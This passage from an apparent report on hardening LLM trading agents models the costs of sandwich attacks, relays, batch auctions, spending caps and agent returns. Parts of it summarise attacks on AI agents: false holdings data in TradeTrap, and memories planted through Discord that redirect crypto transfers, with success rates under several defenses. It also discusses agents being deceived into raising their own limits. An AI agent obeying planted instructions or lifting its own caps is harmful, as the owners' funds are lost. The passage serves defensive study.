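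| Annual cost | Public mempool | Private relay |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attacks | $1,250 | $125 |
| Edge lost to delay | $0 | $23 |
| Total | $1,250 | $148 |

The relay saves the account $1,102 a year. If it stops nine in ten attacks, it is worth using as long as bots would otherwise sandwich more than about one order in 1,000. At $3 per missed trade, the relay would have to miss about 370 more trades a year than the public mempool to cancel out the saving.

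An agent gains less from a private relay if its edge fades faster. If the edge had a half-life of 30 seconds, the extra 12 seconds of delay would cost $1,210, and using the relay would leave the account slightly worse off. The agent would need a relay that adds less than a full block of delay.

The relay also matters less if the agent can use a tight slippage tolerance. When the account trades ether with a tolerance of 0.1 percent, attacks and failed orders in the public mempool cost $144 a year. A relay would cut that by about $90, to about $54 including the delay. For the volatile token, the best tolerance in the earlier table left a cost of $768. A relay would reduce that to about $150 and let the account keep the 1 percent tolerance that such a token needs.

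## Trading only in batch auctions

A private relay hides an order from most bots, but the order's price still depends on the trades that come just before it. A batch auction removes that dependence within each batch by collecting orders over a short interval and settling them together. In the standard design, each asset has one price per batch.

### How a batch sets one price

Suppose five traders each want to buy or sell one ether during the same interval.

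| Trader | Order | Limit price |
|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | At most $2,506 |
| B | Buy | At most $2,503 |
| C | Buy | At most $2,499 |
| D | Sell | At least $2,497 |
| E | Sell | At least $2,501 |

At any price between $2,501 and $2,503, two traders want to buy and two want to sell. If the auction uses the midpoint, A and B each pay $2,502, D and E each receive $2,502, and C doesn't trade.

In a market that handles orders one at a time, D's offer at $2,497 goes to whoever reaches it first. A fast bot could buy D's ether and resell it to A for just under $2,501, the price of the next offer. In the auction, the five orders produce the same price whatever sequence they arrive in, so the bot gains nothing from being early.

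A sandwich attack fails for a similar reason. If a bot enters both a purchase and a sale in this batch, both settle at $2,502 and the bot earns nothing. If it enters only a purchase with a high limit, it raises the price to $2,504.50, but then owns ether bought at that price and has to find a buyer in a later batch.

### The case for batches on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that this rule rewards speed even when everyone learns the same news at the same moment. Suppose news raises a stock's value while a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, is still offering shares at the old price. The market maker rushes to cancel its offer while its rivals try to accept it. If N equally fast firms take part, including the market maker, a rival's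 order arrives first with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 90 percent with ten firms.

The market maker covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which every investor pays. Firms also spend heavily on speed, but this doesn't reduce the profit available to the fastest. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose holding auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. The market maker could then cancel its outdated offer at any point in the interval. If it didn't, its rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to the new value.

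Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how much these races cost. They used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange message records from 2015, which include the failed orders of traders who lost a race. Ordinary market data omit those orders. Each stock in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

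The average race was worth about £2, but together the races amounted to a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent.

For a $2,500 order, 0.5 basis points is about 13 cents. An agent built on a language model is far too slow to win these races, so it pays this tax through wider price gaps. It can also lose money directly if it leaves offers standing in the market. Firms outside the top six supplied 58 percent of the offers taken in races but took only 20 percent themselves.

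### What happened when Taiwan gave up batches

The Taiwan Stock Exchange held an auction about every five seconds until March 23, 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. It had been the only large exchange to rely mainly on batches. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares 100 of its largest stocks with similar Korean stocks before and after the switch. Market makers' losses from prices moving against them after a trade rose by 36.4 percent, a rise that Budish, Cramton and Shim's theory predicts. Market makers' other costs and profits fell, which offset part of this, and the overall cost of trading rose by 5.1 percent. The overall cost didn't change for the least traded third of the stocks. The average increase is about 14 cents on a $2,500 order, close to the London estimate.

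Citadel Securities, a market maker with a stake in continuous trading, reached the opposite conclusion in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022). It found that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled after the switch, and that volatility fell by about 18 percent relative to Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares on offer at the best price and 5.4 percent more volatility.

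The Indriawan study is more convincing on trading costs. It matched individual stocks and excluded the months around the start of the pandemic from its main comparison. Citadel Securities compared whole markets over two full years and used two-minute volatility as a stand-in for the gap between buying and selling prices. But it counted shares at five price levels, not just the best one, so large orders may have become easier to fill even if small ones became more expensive.

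The length of the interval between auctions also matters. Taiwan shortened it from 25 to 5 seconds between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018) found in *Call auction frequency and market quality* that this made the market work better overall.

Batch auctions can also create a cost. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) gives an example in which a seller offers two shares without knowing whether one or two buyers will appear. Some buyers have private information, so each purchase suggests good news. A share is worth $1 if one buyer appears and $2 if two do, and both cases are equally likely.

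A seller who asks $1 for the first share and $2 for the second would break even. If the seller asks $1.50 for the first share, it makes 50 cents whenever only one buyer appears. A rival who undercuts that price would have to sell at $1.50 when two buyers appear and the share is worth $2, so competition doesn't remove the markup. In Eibelshäuser and Smetak's model, the markup can make batches more expensive than continuous trading when the market is busy and informed trading is common.

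An agent that trades stocks has little opportunity to use frequent batch auctions, which handled about 1.5 percent of trading on European venues in January 2019. Most exchanges also open and close the day with an auction, which would suit an agent whose signals last for weeks. But if a signal has a half-life of 30 minutes, less than 2 percent of its edge would remain after a three-hour wait for the closing auction.

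### How CoW Protocol uses solvers

An agent that trades tokens on Ethereum has more choice. The largest batch auction service, CoW Protocol, handled $11.2 billion of trades there in September 2025. That figure comes from an updated version of *Fair Combinatorial Auction for Blockchain Trade Intents* (Canidio and Henneke, 2024), whose authors work for CoW Protocol.

The user signs a message, called an intent, instead of sending a transaction to a pool. The intent states which tokens to trade, how much, the worst acceptable price and when the offer expires. CoW Protocol collects intents off the blockchain and passes them to solvers, firms whose programs compete to fill them. A solver can match two users with each other, trade with pools or supply tokens from its own holdings. Alqithami points out that this separates an agent's decision about what to trade from the work of executing the trade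 in a hostile market.

CoW Protocol originally chose one solver to fill a whole batch. The winning bid could deliver the most total value and still give one user a worse deal than a separate auction for that user's order would have. In 2025, it began moving to a design in which solvers bid on single orders as well as groups, and several solvers can win. The new design rejects any group bid that gives an order less than the available bids on that order alone, according to CoW Protocol's documentation.

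Everyone in a batch who trades the same pair of tokens in the same direction must get the same price. That rule does little for an order that settles alone, as many do. Zhang, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *RediSwap*, examined 663,831 CoW Protocol orders from September 2023 to August 2024 and found that 76.94 percent of batches held one order and another 17.6 percent held two. Larger batches contain more orders, so the share of orders that settled alone was lower, at most about 60 percent. These data predate the new auction design. But CoW Protocol handles about 2,000 tokens, so even two orders in the same batch may involve unrelated tokens.

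When an order settles alone, only competition among solvers and its own limit price protect it. Suppose the example account offers 2,500 USDC for at least 0.99 ether when the market would supply 1 ether. A solver without rivals could deliver 0.99 ether and keep the remaining 0.01, worth $25, which is as much as a sandwich attack could take. If a second solver bids 0.998 ether, the account loses only $5. A solver that buys from a public pool can also be sandwiched, so its bid has to allow for that risk.

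After CoW Protocol altered its solver rewards and introduced a fee of about 2 basis points in December 2025, the largest solver's share of trading value rose from 29.6 to 39.5 percent, while the number of active solvers stayed at about 22 (Zhang 2026, *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*). The gains went mainly to solvers filling large orders. Trading became less concentrated for orders below $10,000, which is good for a small account.

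Zhang detected no change in the average price users received, but the test could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 7 basis points. On a $2,500 order, 7 basis points is $1.75, which is more than a third of the example account's edge.

### The prices users get

Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, compared trades on CoW Protocol and two similar services, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion, with simulated swaps in pools on Uniswap, a large blockchain exchange. The trades took place between August 2023 and February 2024. The comparison used this measure:

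execution welfare = (tokens received from the solver − tokens from the pool after blockchain fees) / tokens from the pool after blockchain fees

For trades between ether and USDC, all three services beat Uniswap's older V2 pools, but only CoW Protocol did consistently better than the newer V3 pool. Its advantage over V3 generally exceeded 20 basis points on the largest trades. Results for small trades varied widely, so the study is least useful for orders of around $2,500, or about one ether.

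The results for PEPE, a more speculative token, depended heavily on the choice of benchmark. CoW Protocol beat the V3 pool by more than 5 percent on trades smaller than one ether. However, most of the money available for trading PEPE was in the V2 pool, and CoW Protocol barely improved on that one.

The benchmark is a simulated swap in a single pool, so it is easier to beat than a modern trading program that splits an order across several. But a simulated swap can't be sandwiched, so the study doesn't count the attacks a user avoids by trading in a batch auction. The benchmark is therefore roughly comparable to an order that reaches one pool safely through a relay.

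Yuminaga and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't measure waiting time. The blockchain records when a trade settles but not when the user asked for it, and they simulated each pool swap in the block where the solver's trade settled. If ether rose 0.3 percent while a buyer waited, both prices in the comparison would include the rise, so the buyer's loss would not appear. The data also exclude orders that no solver filled.

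There is some further evidence that CoW Protocol's prices are competitive. Zhang, Yang and Zhang replayed past orders through RediSwap, an exchange design they proposed. With no pool fee, RediSwap beat UniswapX on 89 percent of orders but only about matched CoW Protocol. They suggest that CoW Protocol's solvers have to offer the best price to win, while a UniswapX solver can fill an order at its current limit without improving on it.

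### Losses that batches don't prevent

An agent that sells because it believes a false report of an arrest can lose money when the price recovers, even if the auction was fair. Batch auctions also don't protect an agent from a counterparty who knows more about the asset. Solvers may have this advantage, because they can watch prices elsewhere while an order waits and fill it only if the market moves in their favor.

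A trader that predicts other traders' orders can also exploit them across batches. The bot on Base that predicted its victims' orders held tokens for about six seconds. In a market with five-second auctions, a similar bot could buy in one auction and sell in the next, where its victim's order would raise the price. An agent with a regular routine would therefore still have a reason to vary its timing.

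Batch auctions are a poor fit for strategies that need immediate execution. An agent trying to limit its losses in a crash may not be able to wait, and it can't be sure that its order will fill. A trader who buys a token in one market to sell it in another risks having only one half of the trade go through.

### Whether the example account should use batches

This example assumes that batches stop all sandwich attacks, that a fifth of the account's orders are for tokens with no batch market, and that the rest wait one minute. The one-minute figure is a guess. The last column shows an account that uses batches where they exist and a relay for everything else.

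| Annual cost | Batches only | Relay only | Batches and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit forgone on 200 orders | $600 | $0 | $0 |
| Sandwich attacks | $0 | $125 | $25 |
| Edge lost to delay | $91 | $23 | $96 |
| Total | $691 | $148 | $121 |

Using only batches costs $543 more than using only a relay, mainly because it means giving up many trades. Combining the two costs slightly less than using the relay alone, as long as the wait for a batch stays below about 78 seconds.

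CoW Protocol's fee of 2 basis points would erase that advantage. It adds $400 a year on 800 orders, which raises the cost of the combination to $521. To make up for this, solvers would have to deliver prices almost 2 basis points better than the account gets through a relay. They may well do so, but the published studies are not precise enough to show it for orders of this size.

Several changes would make a batch-only policy better than a relay, leaving the fee aside:

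- **More tokens with batch markets:** The account would have to miss no more than about 12 of its 1,000 orders a year.
- **Less reliable relays:** Bots would have to sandwich about 27 relayed orders a year, not the assumed five.
- **Better prices from solvers:** An improvement of 2.7 basis points on the 800 batch orders would cover the difference. With CoW Protocol's fee, it would take 4.7.

The last condition is more realistic for large trades, where CoW Protocol's measured advantage was greatest.

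The one-minute wait costs much more if the edge fades faster. With a half-life of 30 seconds, only $1.25 of the $5 edge would remain after the wait, less than the $2 it costs to place the order. An auction every five seconds, as in Taiwan before 2020, would cost such an account at most 55 cents of its edge per order, compared with $1.21 for a relay that adds 12 seconds.

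## Capping trades and keeping funds behind spending limits

The earlier defenses make bad trades less likely but won't stop all of them. A spending limit caps how much the agent can move, which bounds the losses from the trades that get through. A wallet, a broker or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) enforces the limit regardless of the agent's reasoning.

### The most an agent can lose

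With a cap per day, week or other period,

greatest loss = the lower of (money within reach) and (cap per period × periods before someone notices)

Suppose the example account allows transfers of $500 a day. A thief can take at most $500 if the owner notices the same day, and $3,500 if the owner takes a week to notice. Over a month the cap would allow $15,000, which is more than the account holds, so the thief can take all $10,000. Part of a period counts as a whole one, because the thief can take the full amount as soon as the cap resets.

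Alerts help owners notice a problem sooner, and both Robinhood and Interactive Brokers notify customers of each trade, but the owner still has to stop the agent. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel its pending orders, so the owner should check for those separately.

The formula also assumes that the agent can't lose more than it has. Borrowing breaks that assumption, and so does short selling, because a short seller's losses keep growing as the price rises. Interactive Brokers allows neither in the accounts it offers for autonomous trading.

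### What each limit covers

A cap on each order limits the damage from a single mistake. In Wang and Saxena's backtest, fake news triggered purchases of $16,000 each, which a $2,500 cap would have cut by 84 percent. A daily cap limits the total damage from a burst of orders or transfers. Circle, which issues USDC, lets owners of its agent wallets set caps per transaction, day, week and month, and it rejects any request that exceeds a cap. The default is 100 USDC a month.

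These caps count only USDC and its euro equivalent, and they don't restrict which smart contracts the agent uses. Circle therefore recommends adding a list of approved contracts for every blockchain the agent trades on. A new limit also doesn't cancel old allowances, which are permissions for a contract to withdraw tokens from the wallet. Owners should review these, and it is safer to approve only the amount each trade needs.

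An owner can combine caps with a list of approved recipients. In an example from Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies*, a wallet will send up to 1 ether to any address and up to 2 ether to an approved one. These limits might suit an agent that pays many small suppliers, but with ether at $2,500, they would let the example account send a quarter of its money to a stranger in one transaction. A trading agent rarely needs to pay strangers, so its list can include only the exchanges it uses and the owner's reserve.

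The owner should also list the assets the agent may buy, because money spent on a worthless token is lost even if the agent buys it through an approved exchange. But the agent then can't buy new tokens until the owner adds them to the list.

A smart contract can hold each withdrawal for a set time, such as 24 hours, so the owner has time to cancel it. This delay suits a reserve better than a trading wallet, because trades have to settle quickly.

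Keeping most of the money in a reserve limits the loss even if every other control fails. Brokers do this with separate accounts. A Robinhood agent can read all the customer's accounts, including their transaction histories, but it can trade only in a dedicated one. The tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* let an agent place and cancel orders but not withdraw money. Interactive Brokers introduced a similar "AI Partition" in October 2026. It holds only cash the customer transfers in, and the broker also slows the agent's orders.

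The disclosures on the Interactive Brokers page are confusing because one sentence describes these limits and the next warns that linking an AI provider gives its agents full control of the account "without any controls or limits". The warning mentions browser-based agents, so it may be about agents that log in as the customer. An owner who wants the partition's protection should not also give an agent the main login.

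On a blockchain, the equivalent is a small wallet with its own key. Coinbase keeps the private keys of its agent wallets in its own systems, so the agent never has access to them and can't be tricked into revealing them.

### Bad trades that stay within every cap

A cap on transfers doesn't limit trading losses. Suppose the example account can't send money out at all and no order can exceed $2,500. If the agent places four $2,500 orders a day and false information makes it lose 3 percent on each, it loses $75 per order, or $300 a day. After 17 trading days, half of the account is gone, even though every order was within the cap. A daily cap on orders wouldn't help unless it were low enough to block normal trading too.

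A loss limit fits this problem better. If the broker or wallet halts trading once the account has lost $500 in a week, the agent stops after seven such orders. But bad luck can also trigger the limit. If the result of each order has a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, and results are independent and normally distributed, a $500 limit would halt an account that nobody is exploiting about once in 30 years, and a $250 limit would halt it about three times a year. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so both limits would trigger more often.

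The loss limit has to use the broker's or blockchain's records, because the agent's own figures may be wrong. *TradeTrap* tested this by giving agents false figures for their holdings. Each agent started with $5,000 in a one-month simulation using about 100 large American stocks.

The procedural agent, which followed set steps, kept selling shares it didn't have because its figures always showed that it held shares in the target stock. Its positions averaged 647 percent of its capital. The market rose, and the agent lost 61.02 percent, compared with a gain of 0.91 percent when its figures were correct.

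The adaptive agent, which chose its own steps, always saw its holding of the target stock as zero, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.81 to 9.83 percent because it was buying in a rising market, not because it resisted the attack. It was equally mistaken about its holdings, and its volatility rose by almost half.

An attacker would need access to the agent's software to do this, and each result comes from a single month. The simulated exchange's own records stayed correct, so a cap on the size of each position, calculated from those records, would have restrained both agents. A ban on short selling would have prevented the procedural agent's loss.

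Position caps would have helped less against another attack in the same study, which added fake trades to the agents' saved records, because neither agent took extreme positions. The adaptive agent's return still fell from 7.81 to 1.88 percent, and the procedural agent's fell from 0.99 to −0.17 percent.

### Why the agent can't enforce its own limits

Lobstar Wilde, the bot that gave away its holdings in February 2026, had instructions to "make no mistakes". SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarizes the account given by the bot's builder. A software crash wiped the bot's recent context, including the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens of a currency named after it. After a restart, it bought a small amount more to tip a stranger. When it checked its balance, it mistook the total for the new purchase and sent everything.

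The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. The bot's figure was about $250,000, while SolanaFloor puts their market value at about $441,000. The recipient reportedly sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large sale.

The intended tip was about $300. A cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked the mistake, but only if the cap covered that token and not just USDC.

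Someone can also plant a false memory in an agent. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents that stores conversations from different platforms in a shared memory. They planted false instructions through a Discord chat. When a user on X later asked the agent to send a small amount of test currency to one address, it sent the currency to the address in the planted instructions instead.

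They then tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on a set of blockchain tasks. The strongest, Claude Sonnet 3.7, resisted almost all instructions hidden in outside data but acted on 55.1 percent of planted memories. Telling the models to beware of harmful instructions, or to ask the user before any financial transaction, worked much better against hidden instructions than against planted memories. A false memory looks like a record of something the agent has already accepted. The rule about asking the user is also only text that the model must interpret, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

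Programs that scan for malicious text did not solve the problem either. The best of three scanners missed about half of the planted memories, and another flagged 40 percent of harmless tasks.

Patlan and colleagues found that retraining the model worked far better than putting a warning in the prompt. They tested a small Qwen model on 31 simple tasks and 121 attacks.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed correctly under attack |
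|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 44.6% |
| Warning in the prompt | 55.4% | 19.0% |
| Retraining on examples of attacks | 1.7% | 85.1% |

Even after retraining, two of the 121 attacks worked, and one success can empty a wallet. The retrained model may also do worse against attacks unlike those in its training examples.

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, but newer agents have similar problems. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, one of them by poisoning an agent's memory.

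### Who should be able to raise a limit

If the agent can raise its own spending limit, all the money it can reach is at risk. False information that convinces the agent to make a large trade can also convince it that the trade justifies a higher limit. Only the owner should be able to raise the limit, using a device or account that the agent can't access.

Amazon enforces the spending cap in its agent payment service outside the model, so malicious instructions to the model can't lift it. Cobo, which provides agent wallets, locks the limits once the agent's mandate takes effect. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each policy change. The code protects the owner only if the agent can't read the mailbox that receives it, so an agent that handles email needs a separate mailbox.

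A lower limit should take effect immediately, while an increase can take effect a day later. The owner should also check the reason for an increase independently, because a deceived agent will repeat the false information in its explanation.

An agent can also ask its owner to approve every trade, and Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes trade approvals as on by default. But Patlan and colleagues argue that manual confirmation defeats the purpose of automation and should be a last resort. If the owner takes ten minutes to reply, requiring approval for every order would cost the example account $1,030 a year in lost edge, compared with about $21 for requiring it only for 20 unusual orders.

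### Matching the size of an order to the evidence

An agent can trade less when it has less reason to trust a report. The table assumes, as before, that a true report earns the example account $3 on a $2,500 order and a false one loses $75. The suggested order size is proportional to the expected profit, not counting any cost of waiting for confirmation.

| Evidence | True reports per false one | Expected profit on $2,500 | Order size |
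|---|---|---|---|
| One unconfirmed post | 21 | −$0.57 | None |
| Confirmation from an independent source | 125 | $2.38 | About $2,000 |
| Official filing, treated as certain | – | $3.00 | $2,500 |

A broker can't judge the evidence for a trade, so the owner's code has to set the size of each trade, below the broker's fixed cap. The code should base the size on the results of checks, such as whether a filing exists, rather than on the model's stated confidence, which planted text can raise.

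Smaller orders earn less, but the loss can be modest. Suppose a trade has an average return μ and a variance σ². An account that stakes a fraction f of its money on each such trade grows by about

growth per trade = fμ − f²σ²/2

Growth is greatest when f = μ/σ², which traders call the Kelly stake. An account that bets a fraction c of that stake keeps this share of the maximum growth:

share of growth kept = 2c − c²

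| Stake, as a multiple of the Kelly stake | Share of maximum growth kept |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0% |

Betting half the Kelly stake keeps 75 percent of the growth and halves the size of the swings. It also protects against overconfidence. If the true edge is only half the owner's estimate, the Kelly stake calculated from that estimate is twice the stake that maximizes growth, and it produces no growth. Betting half the calculated amount would then be exactly right.

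Only an agent that already bets close to the maximum can get this bargain, and the example account doesn't. With an average profit of 12 basis points after trading costs and a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, its Kelly stake would be more than five times its entire balance. It stakes a quarter of the balance, so halving its orders would cost it almost half of its growth. The formula gives such a large stake partly because it leaves out theft, so it shouldn't be used to decide how much money to leave within the agent's reach.

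### What a smaller wallet costs the example account

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a thief will drain the example account's wallet. With all $10,000 in the wallet, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. With $2,500 in the wallet and the rest in a reserve, the expected loss falls to $250.

The smaller wallet can fund only one full-size order at a time, so the agent will sometimes miss a trade while its money is tied up. If it misses 50 trades a year at $3 each, that costs another $150. The total is $400, so the smaller wallet saves $600 a year. The saving depends on how likely a theft is.

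| Yearly chance of a drained wallet | Annual cost with $10,000 exposed | Annual cost with $2,500 exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1,000 | $400 |
| 1 in 50 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 in 200 | $50 | $163 |

The smaller wallet is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 50. An agent that signs its own blockchain transactions and reads messages from strangers could plausibly face a risk that high. The risk should be much lower at a broker that doesn't let the agent withdraw money. There, a separate account mainly limits trading losses.

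These figures assume that the wallet doesn't refill automatically after a theft. If the reserve topped it up to $2,500 every morning and the owner noticed only on the third day, a thief could take $7,500. The owner should approve each top-up, or at least set a monthly cap on them.

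## Whether a hardened agent still covers its costs

The table adds up the example account, which would earn $2,500 a year if nobody attacked it.

| Per year | No defenses | Hardened | Defense used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income if nobody attacks | $2,500 | $2,500 | |
| False reports | −$900 | −$408 | Waiting for a second source |
| Anticipatory traders | −$500 | −$375 | Random sizes and delays |
| Sandwich attacks | −$1,250 | −$148 | Private relay |
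| Drained wallet | −$1,000 | −$400 | Small wallet, rest in reserve |
| Net income | −$1,150 | $1,169 | |

The hardened account's four deductions total $1,331. About $650 of that is losses the defenses don't prevent. The other $681 is the cost of the defenses, mostly from delay and missed trades, and they prevent $3,000 of losses. If every kind of attack became rarer in the same proportion, the defenses would cost more than they save once an undefended account's losses to attacks fell below about $830 a year.

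These figures are averages over years with and without a theft. The undefended account loses everything in the one year in ten with a theft, but in other years it loses only $150, which its owner could easily attribute to bad luck.

### The edge needed to break even

Each basis point of edge brings in $250 a year on 1,000 orders of $2,500. The hardened account keeps about $218 of that after delays and missed trades. Its other costs and losses come to $3,200 whatever the edge is, so with an edge of e basis points,

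net income ≈ $218 × e − $3,200

This is zero at an edge of about 15 basis points.

| Edge (basis points) | Nobody attacks, no defenses | Attacked, no defenses | Attacked, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0 | −$3,650 | −$1,016 |
| 15 | $1,250 | −$2,400 | $77 |
| 20 | $2,500 | −$1,150 | $1,169 |
| 25 | $3,750 | $100 | $2,261 |

With an edge of 10 basis points, the account earns nothing even without attackers, so no defense can make it profitable. The defenses determine whether the account makes money, but only when its edge is between about 15 and 25 basis points.

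### What the sum leaves out

The inputs are invented, and some of them would not apply to the same account. An account that trades large stocks through a broker would lose almost nothing to sandwich attacks, wallet thieves or anticipatory traders. It would earn $1,600 a year without defenses and $2,092 with source checks, and it would break even at about 11 basis points.

The costs of delay also overlap. An order that has waited ten minutes for a second source has less edge left to lose to a relay's delay, so adding up the separate costs overstates the total. The error is only about $7 a year for this account, but it matters much more for an agent whose edge fades in seconds.

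Attackers will adapt too, because once agents start waiting for a second source, attackers have reason to fake two. If losses from the attacks that still succeed tripled, from $650 to $1,950, the hardened account would lose a net $131 a year.

### What AI traders have earned with live prices

The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the research lab nof1. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models traded cryptocurrency with $10,000 each. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. The combined $60,000 fell to about $42,300.

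A later season used technology stocks. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reported that only Grok 4.2 was in profit after two weeks. Grok had come fifth of six in the first season.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a six-week test that began in April 2026. Ten models started with $100,000 each and traded mainly currencies at live prices. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9 percent for Qwen to a loss of 15.1 percent for DeepSeek, the runner-up in Alpha Arena. DeepSeek was one of three models that made more than 1,000 trades.

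These contests are too short and have too few contestants to measure an edge. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report far more data, from two services that their company runs. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' ether for 21 days in early 2026, in a market of 12 speculative tokens on Base. Only 16.2 percent finished with a profit, and the median agent kept 49 percent of its money. The designers deliberately set fees high, at 2.3 percent (230 basis points) per swap, compared with the 8 basis points that the example account pays. An edge of 20 basis points would not have covered the fee.

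The second service had ordinary fees, and its agents still lost money. They traded crypto derivatives from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated balances of $10,000 at live prices. In the final week, 15 percent of active agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of human retail traders on the same exchange. The human figure comes from the exchange's leaderboard, which may overstate how well human traders do. Over the first seven weeks, the agents lost $217,000 at a standard fee rate and would have lost $148,000 without fees, so they had no trading edge for a defense to protect.

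*When Agents Trade* (2025), a live benchmark of stock and cryptocurrency trading, concluded that agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time" and often beat holding the asset. But one agent design's returns on Tesla ranged from −38.72 to 21.91 percent depending on its language model, and no model or design was consistently the best.

### Returns compared with a simple index

The most careful comparison with an index is a backtest in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026). Six models traded 56 large American stocks in three periods: a rising market in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000, could hold up to ten stocks, and made decisions after every fifth market close. Orders filled at the next day's opening price, with trading costs of at least 5 basis points. The table shows the agents' average returns in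 runs that hid company names and dates, alongside the returns of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| | 2026 (to November 11) | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |
| SPY | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |

The agents lost less than the index in 2022 because they held a lot of cash, which then lowered their returns in 2026. To separate this effect from skill, Wang calculated each run's alpha, which is its return minus what its exposure to the market and to common styles of stock would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to 0.1.

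Wang also scored 9,101 purchases and sales by how the stock did against SPY over the next five trading days. The average decision lost 10 basis points, with an interval from −30 to +9. Even the top of that range is below the 15 basis points the hardened example account needs. The comparison is inexact because these agents traded weekly and only in the most closely watched stocks, and Wang notes that the results don't cover small companies.

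The index is also the right benchmark for the example account. The account's $1,169 is a return of 11.7 percent on $10,000. SPY returned 12.1 percent in just over ten months of 2026 with no attackers to defend against, though it lost 18.6 percent in 2022.

### Why backtests look better

Many published agents beat the market in backtests, perhaps partly because the models' training data included what happened in the test period. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites a study in which trading agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51 to 62 percent when the test period moved past the end of the training data. It also reports that telling a model to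 ignore information about later events did not help.

A model's memory of a period doesn't always produce a profit, so it can't explain every good backtest. GPT-5.6 Luna forecast no better when Wang showed it real company names. The main difference was that it held more stock in those runs.

Mistiming news in a backtest can inflate results even without a language model. Wang tested a rule that bought a stock after good earnings headlines and sold it short after bad ones. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline was available only from the minute of its publication and trades were made at the next opening price. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed, which the first version traded on at prices set before they were published. A backtest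 with this error could therefore show the example account's entire edge even if the account had none.

Backtests also tend to simplify trading. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that a backtest that only charges a commission leaves out the price gap, failed orders and delay. Much of the burden the defenses add is delay, so a backtest that ignores it can't show whether a hardened agent makes money.

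### The cost of running the agent

Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations to several leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. The replay cost $8.25 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and $203.61 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents per decision.

Most decisions don't lead to a trade. Agents on the second service took about 16 turns for every filled order. At that rate, the example account would need 16,000 decisions a year to fill its 1,000 orders. Those decisions would cost about $315 with the cheaper model or $7,800 with the more expensive one. The account's $500 budget for models and data covers only the cheaper model.

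Paying for longer reasoning may not help either. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models rank 100 stocks on 241 days in 2024, with different amounts of reasoning but the same information and trading rules. None of nine comparisons showed a reliable gain after trading costs. In a repeated test with DeepSeek on news with the names removed, a little reasoning did about 9 basis points a day worse than none.

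Source checks raise costs because the agent has to read more. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of agents that trade options, models read 2 to 78 times as much text as they wrote, so input can make up most of the cost. The $408 for checking reports excludes this extra reading, which would add $5 to $122 a year at 2 to 49 cents for each of 250 checks.

These prices are falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches that score and slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. An owner who always switches to the newest model may save much less.

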